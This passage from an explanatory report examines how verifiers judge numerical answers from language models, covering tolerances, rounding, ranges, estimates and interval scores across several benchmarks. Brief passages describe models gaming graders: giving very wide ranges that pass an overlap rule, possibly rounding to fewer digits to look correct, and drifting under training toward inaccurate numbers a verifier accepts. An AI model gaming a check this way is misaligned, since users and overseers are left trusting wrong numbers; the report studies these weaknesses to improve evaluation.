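and the rule |x − g| ≤ h tests whether x is a correctly rounded version of g. VeriFin uses this rule. For 46.2 kWh, h is 0.05 kWh, and for 47 kWh it is 0.5 kWh. Whole numbers that end in zero are ambiguous, since the writer of "50 kWh" may have rounded to the nearest 1 or the nearest 10. The rule also gives vague answers more room, so a question may need to say how many digits it wants.

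Significant figures are the digits that show how precise a number is, so 46.7 and 0.0467 both have three. Rounding to s significant figures changes a number by at most

5 × 10^(−s)

of its value, which is 0.5% for three figures and 5% for two.

The correct grid energy is 42 ÷ 0.9 = 46.667 kWh, and the answer's figure is 0.467 kWh too low:

| Rule | Largest difference allowed | Verdict on 46.2 kWh |
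|---|---|---|
| Absolute, 0.5 kWh | 0.5 kWh | accepted |
| Relative, 5% | 2.33 kWh | accepted |
| Relative, 1% | 0.467 kWh | exactly on the boundary |
| Relative, 0.5% | 0.233 kWh | rejected |
| Half a unit in the last place | 0.05 kWh | rejected |

With a 1% tolerance, small details decide whether a verifier accepts 46.2, because it is exactly 1% below the unrounded reference value. In exact arithmetic, a rule of "at most 1%" accepts it and "less than 1%" rejects it. If the verifier first rounds the reference value to 46.7, the error becomes 1.07% and both rules reject it. The way the program calculates the reference also matters, because computers store most decimals inexactly. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the "at most" rule accepts 46.2 if the reference is calculated as 60 × 0.7 ÷ 0.9, but rejects it if the reference is calculated as 60 × (0.8 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9. A developer should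 therefore avoid a tolerance that equals the error from a likely mistake.

### Combining the rules

A relative tolerance alone can reject a correctly rounded number. If the model had written "47 kWh", it would have been right to the nearest kilowatt-hour, but 47 is 0.7% above 46.667 and would fail a 0.5% test. A verifier can avoid this by using the largest of the three allowances:

|x − g| ≤ max(a, b|g|, h).

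With b = 0.5% and a very small a, this rule accepts 47 kWh because h is 0.5 kWh. It rejects 46.2 kWh because the largest allowance for that answer is 0.233 kWh.

The combined rule also handles reference values of zero. For example, the energy from the grid minus the energy stored minus the heat should be exactly zero, but a program that rounds the heat to 4.7 kWh may get a remainder of 0.03 kWh. The relative error would then be 0.03 divided by zero, which is undefined. Writing the relative rule as |x − g| ≤ b|g| avoids the division, but it allows no difference when g is zero, however large b is. Python's `isclose` function uses the larger of a relative and an absolute tolerance, but the absolute one is zero unless the programmer sets it, so by default it has the same problem.

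Relative error also makes little sense on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. The same one-degree difference between 20 °C and 21 °C is 5% in Celsius but only 0.3% in kelvin, so an absolute tolerance is the natural choice for temperatures.

The absolute allowance also has to suit the quantity. Guan and colleagues label a financial answer correct if it is within 1% or one unit of the reference value. The one-unit allowance is harmless for revenue in millions of dollars, but for a ratio such as 0.3 it would allow any answer from −0.7 to 1.3.

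### Numbers that allow no tolerance

Some numbers are correct only if they match exactly. If a battery pack has 108 cells in series, an answer of 107 is wrong, even though it is off by less than 1%. Identifiers must also match exactly, so "USB 3.1" is wrong if the correct answer is "USB 3.2". Years need an exact match too, because a 1% tolerance on 2025 would accept any year from 2005 to 2045.

Defined constants are also exact. An inch is 25.4 mm and the speed of light is 299,792,458 m/s, both by definition. An answer may still round the speed of light to 3.00 × 10⁸ m/s, so the verifier should allow only for rounding to the digits shown. Large counts, such as a country's population, can be estimates, and estimates need a tolerance. The claim record therefore has to include the type of number so that the verifier can choose a rule.

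### How rounded inputs affect the result

The battery answer divides 60,000 Wh by 250 Wh/kg to get a cell mass of 240 kg. If the cell maker rounded the energy density to the nearest 10, the true figure lies between 245 and 255 Wh/kg, and the mass lies between

60,000 ÷ 255 = 235 kg and 60,000 ÷ 245 = 245 kg.

A 60 kWh battery with an energy density of 250 Wh/kg has a mass of 240 kg. If the density was rounded to the nearest 10 Wh/kg, the mass could be between 235 and 245 kg, which is about 2% either way. Someone who had the unrounded density, say 254 Wh/kg, would get 236 kg, and a verifier with a 0.5% tolerance and a reference of 240 kg would wrongly reject it. If the capacity is also rounded and could be anywhere from 59.5 to 60.5 kWh, the range widens to between 233 and 247 kg. The relative uncertainties of the inputs roughly add up in a product or quotient.

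However, allowing for rounded inputs can hide a wrong formula. Suppose the manufacturer rounded the capacity to the nearest kilowatt-hour and the user rounded the loss to the nearest percent. The correct grid energy could then be from 46.0 to 47.3 kWh, a range that includes the faulty 46.2 kWh.

The verifier should therefore run two separate tests. To check whether the calculation follows from its stated inputs, it should treat those inputs as exact and allow only for rounding in the result, which exposes the 46.2 kWh figure. To check whether the result is close to the truth, it should also allow for uncertainty in the inputs.

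### Tolerances calculated from rounding

In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) calculated a tolerance for each type of problem, whereas most tests of language models use one that somebody simply chose. The benchmark tests models on the calculations that hospital physicists do by hand, such as calibrating a radiotherapy beam or working out how thick a treatment room's walls must be. Ten programs generate the problems at three levels of difficulty, and code calculates the reference answers. The grader converts units and applies a relative tolerance.

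The professional protocols for these calculations don't say how close a hand calculation must be to an exact reference, so Nusrat derived the tolerances as follows:

1. Take 300 problems of one type and level, and multiply each decimal input by a random factor within ±0.05%, which is as much as rounding to four significant figures can change it.
2. Do this 20 times for each problem and record the largest change in the answer.
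3. Take the 99th percentile of these changes across the 300 problems.
4. Add the effect of rounding the final answer.
5. Choose the smallest of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% that covers the total.

| Calculation | Effect of input rounding | Effect of final rounding | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of a beam | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Machine setting for a treatment | 0.31% | 0.50% | 1% |
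| Thickness of an X-ray filter | 0.36% | 0.50% | 1% |
| Radioactive decay | 0.82% | 0.50% | 2% |
| Dose from an implanted source | 0.17% | 0.50% | 2% (widened from 1%) |

Radioactive decay needs a wide tolerance because some of its problems ask how long a source takes to decay from activity A₀ to activity A. The time is

t = ln(A₀ ÷ A) ÷ λ,

where λ is the decay constant. A small relative error in A causes a relative error in t that is 1 ÷ ln(A₀ ÷ A) times as large. If the activity has fallen only slightly, so that A₀ ÷ A = 1.1, an error of 0.05% in A becomes 0.52% in the time.

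The procedure doesn't account for rounding in the middle of a calculation. Nusrat doubled the tolerance for implanted sources because solvers have to calculate several distances themselves, and rounding those distances could alone change the dose by up to 1%. The 99th percentile isn't the worst case, so a few correct answers could still fail.

A small tolerance doesn't necessarily make a test hard. In the most difficult calibration problems, the answers vary so little that giving the same number every time would pass 29% of them, even with a 0.5% tolerance. The same strategy would pass at most 8% of the problems of any other type and difficulty level.

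### Which mistakes get through

Nusrat also measured what these tolerances miss. Each problem generator came with a list of mistakes that a physicist might plausibly make, 97 in all, and code to calculate the wrong answer that each would produce. Counting a mistake once for every level at which it can occur gives 180 cases. Nusrat ran each case on 500 sets of inputs and counted how often the grader rejected the result. Some results at the most difficult level were:

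| Calculation and tolerance | Mistake | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment setting, 1% | omitting the correction for distance from the source | 100% |
| Calibration, 0.5% | using a reference temperature of 20 °C instead of 22 °C | 100% |
| Calibration, 0.5% | using the formula for a continuous beam on a pulsed one | 44% |
| Treatment setting, 1% | looking up a depth factor for the wrong field size | 35% |
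| Treatment setting, 1% | omitting a factor for scattered radiation | 10% |
| Radioactive decay, 2% | reading minutes as decimal hours | 9% |
| Dose from an implanted source, 2% | omitting a factor that varies with distance | 2% |
| Calibration, 0.5% | omitting the electrometer correction | 0% |

Whether the grader rejects a wrong answer depends on the size of the error compared with the tolerance, not on how serious the misunderstanding is. In the 146 of 180 cases where the typical error was at least twice the tolerance, the grader rejected 71% to 100% of the wrong answers. In the 26 cases where the typical error was smaller than the tolerance, it rejected at most 48%.

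A smaller tolerance would not solve this. In one published calibration problem, the electrometer correction is 0.9984, so leaving it out changes the dose by 0.16%, while rounding can change a correct calibration by about 0.3%. Any tolerance small enough to catch the omission would also reject some correct answers.

Some of the models' mistakes cancelled out. In all 20 of its most difficult calibrations, GPT-6 Luna used the continuous-beam formula, which lowers the calculated dose. In 14 of them, it also made an error in the beam's quality, which raises the calculated dose. Seven of the 20 answers passed, and four of those seven contained both mistakes.

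### Reading the working

MedPhysBench also tests how well models check calculations. Nusrat gave each model a colleague's calculations, either with every step or with only the final result, and asked whether they were correct. Half of the calculations contained one planted error, always large enough to move the result outside the tolerance.

The best five of the 12 models caught at least 96.7% of the errors in both formats and wrongly flagged at most 4% of correct calculations. But only 22 of the 150 errors changed the result by less than 5%. When it could see the working, GPT-6 Luna caught 64% of those small errors and 93% of the errors that changed the result by more than 20%.

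Several weaker models raised many more false alarms when they saw only the result. The false-alarm rate for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, rose from 5.3% to 38.7%. A model that sees only the result may check it by redoing the calculation, and if it gets the calculation wrong, it will reject correct work.

Seeing the steps helps little if the checker makes the same mistake. Radiotherapy machines often rotate around a point inside the patient. In these problems, that point is slightly closer to the radiation source than the calibration point, so the calculation needs a distance correction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out the correction in 19 of 20 such calculations. In a follow-up test with 20 new sets of inputs, it accepted 17 of 20 worksheets that omitted it. When it saw only the results, it accepted all 20 wrong ones and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones. Nusrat chose this mistake after seeing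 the main results, so the follow-up doesn't show how common such failures are.

### The 5% convention

Tests of chart reading usually allow a relative error of up to 5%. *ChartAgent* (Kaur, Srishankar et al., 2025) lists nine earlier papers that use this tolerance and adopts it too, arguing that it balances strictness against the difficulty of reading a value from a picture. The tolerance is reasonable for an unlabeled bar, whose height a reader can only judge against the axis.

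The argument doesn't carry over to most calculated values. Leaving out the distance correction makes a radiotherapy setting 3.0% to 6.5% too high, depending on the beam, so a 5% tolerance would accept some of the settings that Claude Sonnet 5.5 got wrong. Of its 38 failures among 600 calculations of all types, 21 were within 5% of the reference. A 5% tolerance would have raised its score from 93.7% to 97.2%, but any setting that left out the correction would still give the patient too much radiation if a hospital used it unchecked.

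Even on charts, a 5% tolerance suits some questions better than others. A year could be off by about a century and still count as correct. Counts below 20 must be exact, because an error of one is more than 5%.

Kaur and colleagues also scored their system, ChartAgent, and ten other models with tolerances from 0.1% to 15%. ChartAgent uses software tools to measure bars and other shapes in the image. The table gives the percentage of answers that counted as correct:

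| Tolerance | ChartAgent | GPT-4o | Phi-3 Vision | DePlot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40.16 | 39.19 | 35.38 | 25.95 |
| 1% | 59.84 | 42.14 | 38.57 | 31.19 |
| 3% | 67.84 | 46.48 | 43.95 | 34.90 |
| 5% | 71.39 | 54.53 | 55.32 | 41.39 |
| 10% | 76.63 | 57.76 | 56.19 | 40.33 |
| 15% | 79.53 | 63.48 | 58.38 | 43.19 |

ChartAgent's score nearly doubles between the strictest and the loosest tolerance, so a chart-reading score means little unless the tolerance is reported with it. About one in six of its answers that passed at 5% was more than 1% from the reference. ChartAgent scored highest at every tolerance, but it led GPT-4o by only one point at 0.1%, compared with more than 16 points at every other tolerance. Measuring a bar in pixels gives a value close to the right one much more often than it gives the exact value.

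The other models' scores may not be comparable across tolerances. DePlot's score falls when the tolerance widens from 5% to 10%, which is impossible if the answers and questions stay the same. By the GRIM test, all 15 percentages for the three comparison models outside the 5% row are possible for 2,100 questions, but 12 of them are impossible for the 3,800 questions in the main evaluation. The 5% row and all of ChartAgent's column fit 3,800 questions and not 2,100. The original test set had 2,100 images, and Kaur and colleagues removed 200 with faulty labels, so the other models' scores probably come partly from the uncleaned set. If so, only the 5% row compares the models fairly.

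Kaur and colleagues had GPT-4o put each answer into a standard form, then used code for the 5% comparison because language models applied the threshold inconsistently. But one of their examples of standardizing an answer changes "5K" to 5 to match a reference of 5. That makes sense if the axis is in thousands, but otherwise the change would make an answer a thousand times too large count as correct. MedPhysBench's grader keeps the units and converts them. Nusrat tested it by giving 8,234 reference values an incompatible unit, and it rejected all of them.

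### Wider and stricter rules elsewhere

Liu and colleagues, who had an AI agent redo published cancer studies, counted a number as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published value. They called errors above 5% and up to 10% "close". This tolerance is too wide to be explained by rounding. Even a perfect repetition of the analysis may give a slightly different number, because the cancer registry has revised some of its records and population figures since the original studies.

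The cut-off made little difference to the overall result. Of the 2,190 claims, 1,694 (77.4%) were reproduced, 76 (3.5%) were close and 420 were not reproduced. Raising the limit from 5% to 10% would have added only the 76 close claims to the reproduced total. These totals include claims without numbers, which could not be "close", so the effect on numerical claims alone would be somewhat larger.

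A small relative error can reverse a finding. Medical studies often compare two groups with a hazard ratio, where 1 means equal risk. A published ratio of 1.04 and a recalculated one of 0.99 differ by less than 5%, but the first indicates a higher risk and the second a lower one. A verifier would also need to check whether both values fall on the same side of 1.

Databricks took the opposite approach in *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a set of 133 questions about US Treasury Bulletins, which contain tables of government finances going back to 1939. It designed each question to have one unambiguous answer and to require strict correctness, as financial work does. Strict scoring suits printed figures because a reader can copy them exactly and any calculation from them has a definite result. The difficulty is choosing the right figure, since later bulletins often revise earlier ones and a generous tolerance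 could accept a number from the wrong edition.

### Why no single tolerance separates right from wrong

A wide tolerance hides mistakes of method, and a narrow one rejects legitimate rounding. It would be convenient if mistakes were usually larger than legitimate differences, but in these examples they are mixed together:

| Cause of the difference | Size | Is it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting the electrometer correction in one calibration | 0.16% | yes |
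| Rounding to three significant figures | up to 0.5% | no |
| Using 20 °C instead of 22 °C in a calibration | 0.7% | yes here, though another protocol uses 20 °C |
| Using the wrong formula for the battery's charging loss | 1% | yes |
| Following the published shielding rule instead of the question's version | 1.1% and 2.2% | arguably not |
| Rounding the cells' energy density to the nearest 10 | about 2% | no |
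| Omitting the distance correction in radiotherapy | 3.0% to 6.5% | yes |
| Assuming that the beam points at a wall a quarter of the time | about 13% | arguably not |

The shielding examples come from a fault in MedPhysBench. Its questions about room walls stated a rule that differed slightly from the official report, and they left another assumption open. Gemini 4 Argon followed the report's rule in two answers, and both were marked wrong. It and GPT-6.1 Sol were also marked wrong on another question because they made the open assumption the same way the report's worked examples do. Of the nine answers marked wrong across the best four models, four followed the report. Nusrat found these problems only after the test, kept the original scores and disclosed the effect. Physicists have not yet reviewed the questions independently, so there may be other faults.

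No sensible tolerance would cover a difference of 13%. It is better to state the assumption in the question or, as with the battery's charging time, to calculate a value under each defensible assumption. The tolerance then has to cover only rounding. The verifier can also use two limits, accepting answers with errors below the lower limit, rejecting those with errors above the upper limit, and sending the rest for a closer check of their method.

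### Partial credit for being close

A pass mark treats an answer just outside the tolerance like one that is wrong by a factor of ten. A graded score avoids this. One simple version is

score = max(0, 1 − relative error ÷ r),

where r is the error at which the score reaches zero. If r is 10%, the battery answer's grid energy scores 0.9, and so would any other answer that was 1% off.

Treating a close answer as nearly correct is justified when the harm from an error grows steadily with its size. For someone planning how much electricity to buy, 46.2 kWh is almost as useful as 46.7 kWh. The same holds for many measured quantities, including values read from an unlabelled chart. It doesn't hold for counts and identifiers, or when a decision depends on whether the number reaches a fixed limit. If a fuse blows at 16 A, a calculated current of 15.9 A is very close to a true current of 16.1 A, but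 it would lead someone to conclude wrongly that the fuse will hold.

Closeness to the correct value is a poor measure of whether a model understands the method. In one calibration problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used the right method but misplaced the decimal point, giving 6.828 gray (the unit of radiation dose) instead of 0.6828, which would score zero. In another problem, it wrongly stated that no distance correction was necessary and got a result 3% too high, which would score 0.7. The decimal error is more dangerous if nobody notices it, but it is also much easier to notice.

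An average of graded scores is also hard to interpret. A mean of 0.9 could come from ten answers each 1% off, or from nine perfect answers and one useless one. Reporting the share of answers within several tolerances, as Kaur and colleagues did, distinguishes these cases.

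## How should approximations, ranges and estimates be judged?

A verifier needs to know what the writer was claiming before it can choose a tolerance. An approximate figure may be a rounded exact value ("46.7 kWh" for 46.667 kWh), a range ("between 50 and 56 minutes"), a bound ("at least 42 kWh"), or an estimate of something uncertain ("about 240 kg").

The "about 50 minutes" in the battery answer could be a rounded result or an estimate of how long a real charge would take. The verifier can compare a rounded result with the calculated 50.4 minutes. The length of a real charge also depends on how much the charger slows down, so to check an estimate the verifier needs a measured time or a range of plausible times.

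### Why people read round numbers loosely

If Mary arrives fifteen seconds after three, it would be unreasonable to object to the statement that she arrived at three. The statement is literally false but close enough to the truth for practical purposes, which Lasersohn (1999) calls pragmatic slack in *Pragmatic Halos*. He describes a "halo" of values around the literal one that differ from it only in ways people can ignore in that context. The word "exactly" shrinks the halo.

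The size of the halo depends on what people need to know. In another of Lasersohn's examples, attackers waiting for a town to fall asleep can ignore a few insomniacs at home, but not a few guards on watch. Similarly, a five-minute error in a charging time is harmless to someone having lunch but could be serious for someone catching a ferry.

Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, asks why people interpret precise numbers less loosely than round ones. His example is a Swiss road sign that announces a stop sign in 103 metres, which visitors find ridiculously precise, although "100 metres" would seem unremarkable. A writer who is approximating can choose among several nearby numbers and will normally pick the simplest, so someone who writes 103 instead of 100 probably means 103. Someone who writes 100 may mean exactly that, but the approximate reading is more likely because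 it covers many more possible distances.

*The Rationality of Round Interpretation* develops this last step in terms of probability. Suppose that half of all writers give times to the exact minute, the other half round to the nearest ten, and all times are equally likely. About one in ten of the exact writers will happen to give a multiple of ten, while all the others will. The probability that a multiple of ten came from a writer who was rounding is therefore

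0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91%.

### Would 45 or 55 minutes also do?

Which numbers count as round depends on the unit. Krifka notes that people take "forty-five minutes" more loosely than "forty minutes", because 45 is a whole number of quarter hours and 40 is not. He lists scales of hours, half hours, quarter hours and five-minute steps, and argues that a listener will assume the coarsest scale that includes the number. Applied to the charging time of 50.4 minutes, his scales give:

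| Stated time | Coarsest scale | Times it could stand for | Includes 50.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | quarter hours | 37.5 to 52.5 minutes | yes |
| 50 minutes | five minutes | 47.5 to 52.5 minutes | yes |
| 55 minutes | five minutes | 52.5 to 57.5 minutes | no |
| 60 minutes | hours | 30 to 90 minutes | yes |

By these conventions, 45 minutes or even "an hour" would be acceptable, but 55 minutes would not, although 55 is closer to 50.4 than either. But Krifka makes an exception for contexts that call for precision, such as an arithmetic lesson, and a technical answer that calculates a time from stated inputs is more like an arithmetic lesson than small talk. The difference also matters in practice, because after 45 minutes at 50 kW the battery has gained 37.5 kWh and is at 72.5%, not the 80% the user asked for.

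A verifier should therefore use the finest scale on which a number is still round. For 50 minutes that is the five-minute scale, which allows 2.5 minutes either way. The correct time is 50.4 minutes, so 50 passes and 45 and 55 fail. If the 50 kW had been given as the power measured at the grid connection, the correct time would be 56 minutes and 55 would pass. "51 minutes" isn't round on any of these scales, so it should be correct to the nearest minute, and it fails because 50.4 rounds to 50. Adding "about" probably makes little difference to 50, which readers already take loosely, but it gives "about 51" more room for error.

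### Ranges and bounds

When the true value is known, a range has to contain it and be narrow enough to be useful. "Between ten minutes and five hours" contains 50.4 minutes but would not help anyone plan a journey. The right width depends on the real uncertainty. Here the two interpretations of "50 kW" give 50 and 56 minutes, so "45 to 60 minutes" covers both without being much wider than necessary.

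For a bound, the verifier checks whether the evidence satisfies the inequality. A strict reading is safer for technical answers, where a bound is often a limit that someone must not cross. Some fine-tuned verifiers, as described earlier, accepted "more than $25 million" when the figure in the evidence was $24.9 million. In conversation, people allow some slack even with bounds. Nobody would blame a speaker, in Lauer's example from *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, for saying that Mary was here by three while knowing that she arrived at 3:02. However, Cummins (2019), in *Some contexts requiring precise number meanings*, observes that "100 people attended" can be true when 98 or 102 people attended, but that numbers with modifiers behave differently.

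The evidence may itself be a range, such as the 46.0 to 47.3 kWh that rounded inputs allow for the grid energy. The verdict on a bound then depends on how much of that range satisfies it:

| Claim about the grid energy | Values from 46.0 to 47.3 kWh that satisfy it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| at least 45 kWh | all | accept |
| at least 46.5 kWh | some | abstain |
| at least 48 kWh | none | reject |

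### What happens when any overlap counts

*MaterialFigBENCH* (Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 137 university problems in materials science that require reading a figure. Two experts may read slightly different values from the same graph, so many problems have a range of acceptable answers. In one, the solver must find an activation energy from the slope of a line. An expert judged that readings of each of two points on the line could differ by 0.1 on the vertical axis, so any answer from 185.7 to 198.5 kJ/mol is acceptable.

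Models sometimes answered with a range. Yoshitake and colleagues accepted the answer if any part of it overlapped the reference range. For a reference of 250–275, an answer of 270–300 passed. An answer of 220–250 failed because it only touched the edge, but 220–251 would pass under the same rule.

This rule is too generous. Five sixths of the range 270–300 lies outside the reference range, and a model that gave its midpoint, 285, as a single number would fail. An answer of 0–1,000 would also pass, so a model trained against this rule could learn to give very wide ranges.

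One alternative is to divide the overlap by the total span of the two ranges. For 270–300 this gives

(275 − 270) ÷ (300 − 250) = 10%,

compared with 60% for an answer of 255–270 and 2.5% for 0–1,000. Another is to require that the midpoint be acceptable as a single answer and that the range be no wider than a set limit. The limit is necessary because the midpoint of 100–425 is 262.5, which is acceptable, but the range is thirteen times as wide as the reference.

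### Answers with fewer digits

Yoshitake and colleagues also rejected answers with too few significant figures. In one problem, the solver has to find the maximum load on a metal rod that is 12.8 mm thick and can withstand a stress of 450 N/mm², a value read from a graph. GPT-4o typically gave 57,915 N, which passed because it rounds correctly to three figures. GPT-o1 and GPT-5 gave answers with two significant figures, such as 58 kN, and failed in every trial.

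Under this rule, the answer that passed overstated its precision, because a stress read from a graph can't justify five digits. The answer that failed differed from it by only 0.15%. A verifier could report the value and the precision separately, so that a user who needed three figures would know the answer was correct but not precise enough.

According to Yoshitake and colleagues, the more advanced models in a family tended to give fewer digits, possibly because this makes an answer more likely to look correct. The test doesn't show the reason. The pattern isn't entirely regular, since ChatGPT-5 gave three digits on this problem and ChatGPT-5-thinking gave two. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Excessive rounding also led to wrong answers on three other problems, which no model solved.

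### Scoring estimates by order of magnitude

A tolerance of a few percent makes no sense for a Fermi problem, which asks for an estimate from very little data, because the solver usually multiplies several rough factors. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025) gives the example of how far the sea would rise if the ice caps melted.

Researchers score these estimates on a logarithmic scale. If A is the reference value and A′ is the estimate, the error in orders of magnitude is log₁₀(A′ ÷ A). It is +1 for an estimate ten times too high and −1 for one ten times too low. Relative error would treat these very differently, as 900% and 90%. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021), which introduced a widely used set of Fermi problems, follows the rules of the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and deducts a third of a point for each order of magnitude:

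score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ |log₁₀(A′ ÷ A)|).

An estimate scores 0.90 if it is off by a factor of two, 0.67 if it is off by a factor of ten, and zero if it is off by a factor of a thousand or more.

This scoring should apply only to real estimates, because it would give the battery answer's faulty 46.2 kWh a score of 0.999. Another common rule accepts anything within half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2, so it would accept a charging time of two hours.

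### A worked estimate, and errors that cancel

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built a test called FermiEval from 1,000 Science Olympiad questions. One asks how many pennies it would take to cover the state of Pennsylvania. The state has an area of about 119,000 km², or 1.19 × 10¹¹ m². A US penny is 19.05 mm wide, so in a square grid each takes up 0.01905² = 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ m². The number of pennies is

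1.19 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ = 3.3 × 10¹⁴.

Packing the coins more tightly would raise this to about 3.8 × 10¹⁴, and overlapping them to leave no gaps would take about 5.1 × 10¹⁴. These differences hardly matter on a logarithmic scale, which makes it useful when a question is loosely worded.

But the published answer is 10¹³, which seems to be about 33 times too low. A correct estimate would score only 0.49 against it, while a model that put the state's area at 3,600 km² would get full marks. A verifier that checked the area and the coin's size separately would find both right in the correct estimate and the area wrong in the other.

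It would also catch errors that cancel out. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the errors add up, and a factor that is ten times too small can hide another mistake of the same size:

| State's area | Space per coin | Number of coins | Error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119,000 km² | 3.63 cm² | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0 |
| 12,000 km² | 3.63 cm² | 3.3 × 10¹³ | −1 |
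| 12,000 km² | 0.36 cm² | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0 |

Both factors in the last row are wrong by a factor of ten, but the errors cancel, so the result is right. A reader who reused that area in another calculation would get a wrong answer. If a factor has no source to check it against, the verifier can judge whether the assumed value is plausible and whether the answer states the assumption.

### Why asking several times doesn't help much

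A verifier without a reference answer might ask a model for the same estimate many times and average the results. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 2.51 million answers from 15 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. On 529 Fermi problems, a single answer was within half an order of magnitude of the reference 12% to 34% of the time, depending on the model. It was off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63% of the problems. The study included no frontier models, which may do considerably better.

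Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced its error by only 1.7% in the median case. Fortuna and Bertalanič explain this by splitting each error into three parts:

error = μ + c + u,

where μ is the model's overall bias, c is the additional error it tends to make on that particular question, and u varies from one attempt to the next. Averaging removes only u. The share of the variance that comes from c, written ρ, had a median of 0.906. The number of independent answers that N answers are worth is

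N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

so thirty answers are worth about 1.1.

Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and mixing models never beat the best single model. When copies of a model debated their answers, the spread of the answers fell by 93%, but their shared error stayed the same. So for estimates too, agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy.

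Wrong reference answers could also make errors look shared, but Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged only 5.5% of the answers in their main set as suspect, and removing those changed the results little.

### Scoring a range by its width and its misses

A writer who is unsure of a value can give a range with a confidence level. A 90% interval, for example, should contain the true value nine times out of ten. A score for such ranges should penalise both misses and unnecessary width. It should also be proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

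The interval score has this property. For a range from l to u with confidence 1 − α and a true value y, it is

(u − l) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance from y to the range),

where the distance is zero if the range contains y. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of a miss costs 20 points. Suppose that a real charge takes 54 minutes because the charger slows down near the end:

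| 90% range | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52–56 minutes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 45–60 minutes | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 49–51 minutes | 2 | 3 | 2 + 20 × 3 = 62 |
| 20–120 minutes | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A wide range that contains the true value does much better than a narrow one that misses it, but an extremely wide range does worse than either.

The multiplier 2 ÷ α makes the score proper. Raising the upper limit by one minute always adds one point of penalty, and it removes up to 20 if the true value is above the limit, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The best limits therefore leave a 5% chance that the true value is above the upper limit and a 5% chance that it is below the lower one, which makes an honest 90% interval.

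The score depends on the unit, so the same range scores 60 times as much in seconds as in minutes. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoids this by taking the logarithm of l, u and y first. The width then becomes log(u ÷ l), which has no unit, and questions with very large answers no longer dominate the average.

### Do models' ranges contain the truth as often as claimed?

A single miss doesn't show that a model is overconfident, since good 90% ranges should miss one time in ten. Researchers have to compare many ranges with the true values. Epstein and colleagues did this for Fermi problems, and Qin and Andriushchenko did it for 1,000 questions about news events that happened after the models' training ended. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models for population statistics, such as how common a health condition is. *CausalDS*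 (2026) had models calculate the average effect of a treatment from data.

| Test | Stated confidence | Ranges that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | about 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44%, depending on the model and settings |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 79.1% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| *CausalDS* | 95% | 46% for GPT-6 Astra |

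The tests differ too much to rank the models, but their ranges were consistently too narrow. Each result has weaknesses. Epstein and colleagues used small models that are now old, and any faulty reference answers, like the one for Pennsylvania, would lower their figure. The very low results in Hobor and colleagues' test may be partly due to the questions. One asks for the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high" in conscientiousness, with a "95% confidence interval", but doesn't define "extremely high". A model could also take the interval to mean the small sampling error of a large survey rather than its own uncertainty. The *CausalDS* result comes from at most a few dozen tasks per run.

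*CausalDS* also found that, across 12 models, 72% of the ranges that missed the true value were centred within 25% of it but were too narrow to include it. A verifier that checked only the central estimate would often find nothing seriously wrong with these ranges.

Asking for more confidence doesn't necessarily produce wider ranges. When Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for ranges with 90% confidence, 63% contained the true value. When they asked for 99%, 64% did. More reasoning didn't reliably help in Hobor and colleagues' test. Naming a confidence level does help. When Qin and Andriushchenko left it out, the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the true value fell from 75.3% to 68.2%. Most ranges in technical answers come without a confidence level, so they may well be less reliable than these tests suggest.

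Conformal prediction can correct ranges that are too narrow, provided that the model has already answered similar questions with known answers. In the version that Epstein and colleagues used, a program calculates how far each true value y lay outside the stated range from L to U:

s = max(L − y, y − U),

which is negative if the range contained y. It sorts these distances from smallest to largest and picks one, q, according to the confidence level. With 99 earlier questions and a target of 90%, q is the 90th. Every new range then becomes L − q to U + q. With this correction, the 99% ranges reached the intended coverage, and the average interval score fell by 54%. Hobor and colleagues used a version that adjusts each range in proportion to its width, which brought most of their results close to 95%.

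The correction holds only on average, and only for questions like the earlier ones. A q calculated from charging times in minutes could not be applied to a battery's mass in kilograms. Even the proportional version could fail if a model judged its uncertainty well for one quantity and badly for the other. A developer would therefore need a separate set of checked answers for each kind of estimate.

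## What happens when numerical checks are used as a training reward?

Developers can also use a verifier's results to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, the verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Over thousands of questions, the model shifts towards whatever earns the most reward, which may be accurate numbers or inaccurate ones that the verifier accepts.

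A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

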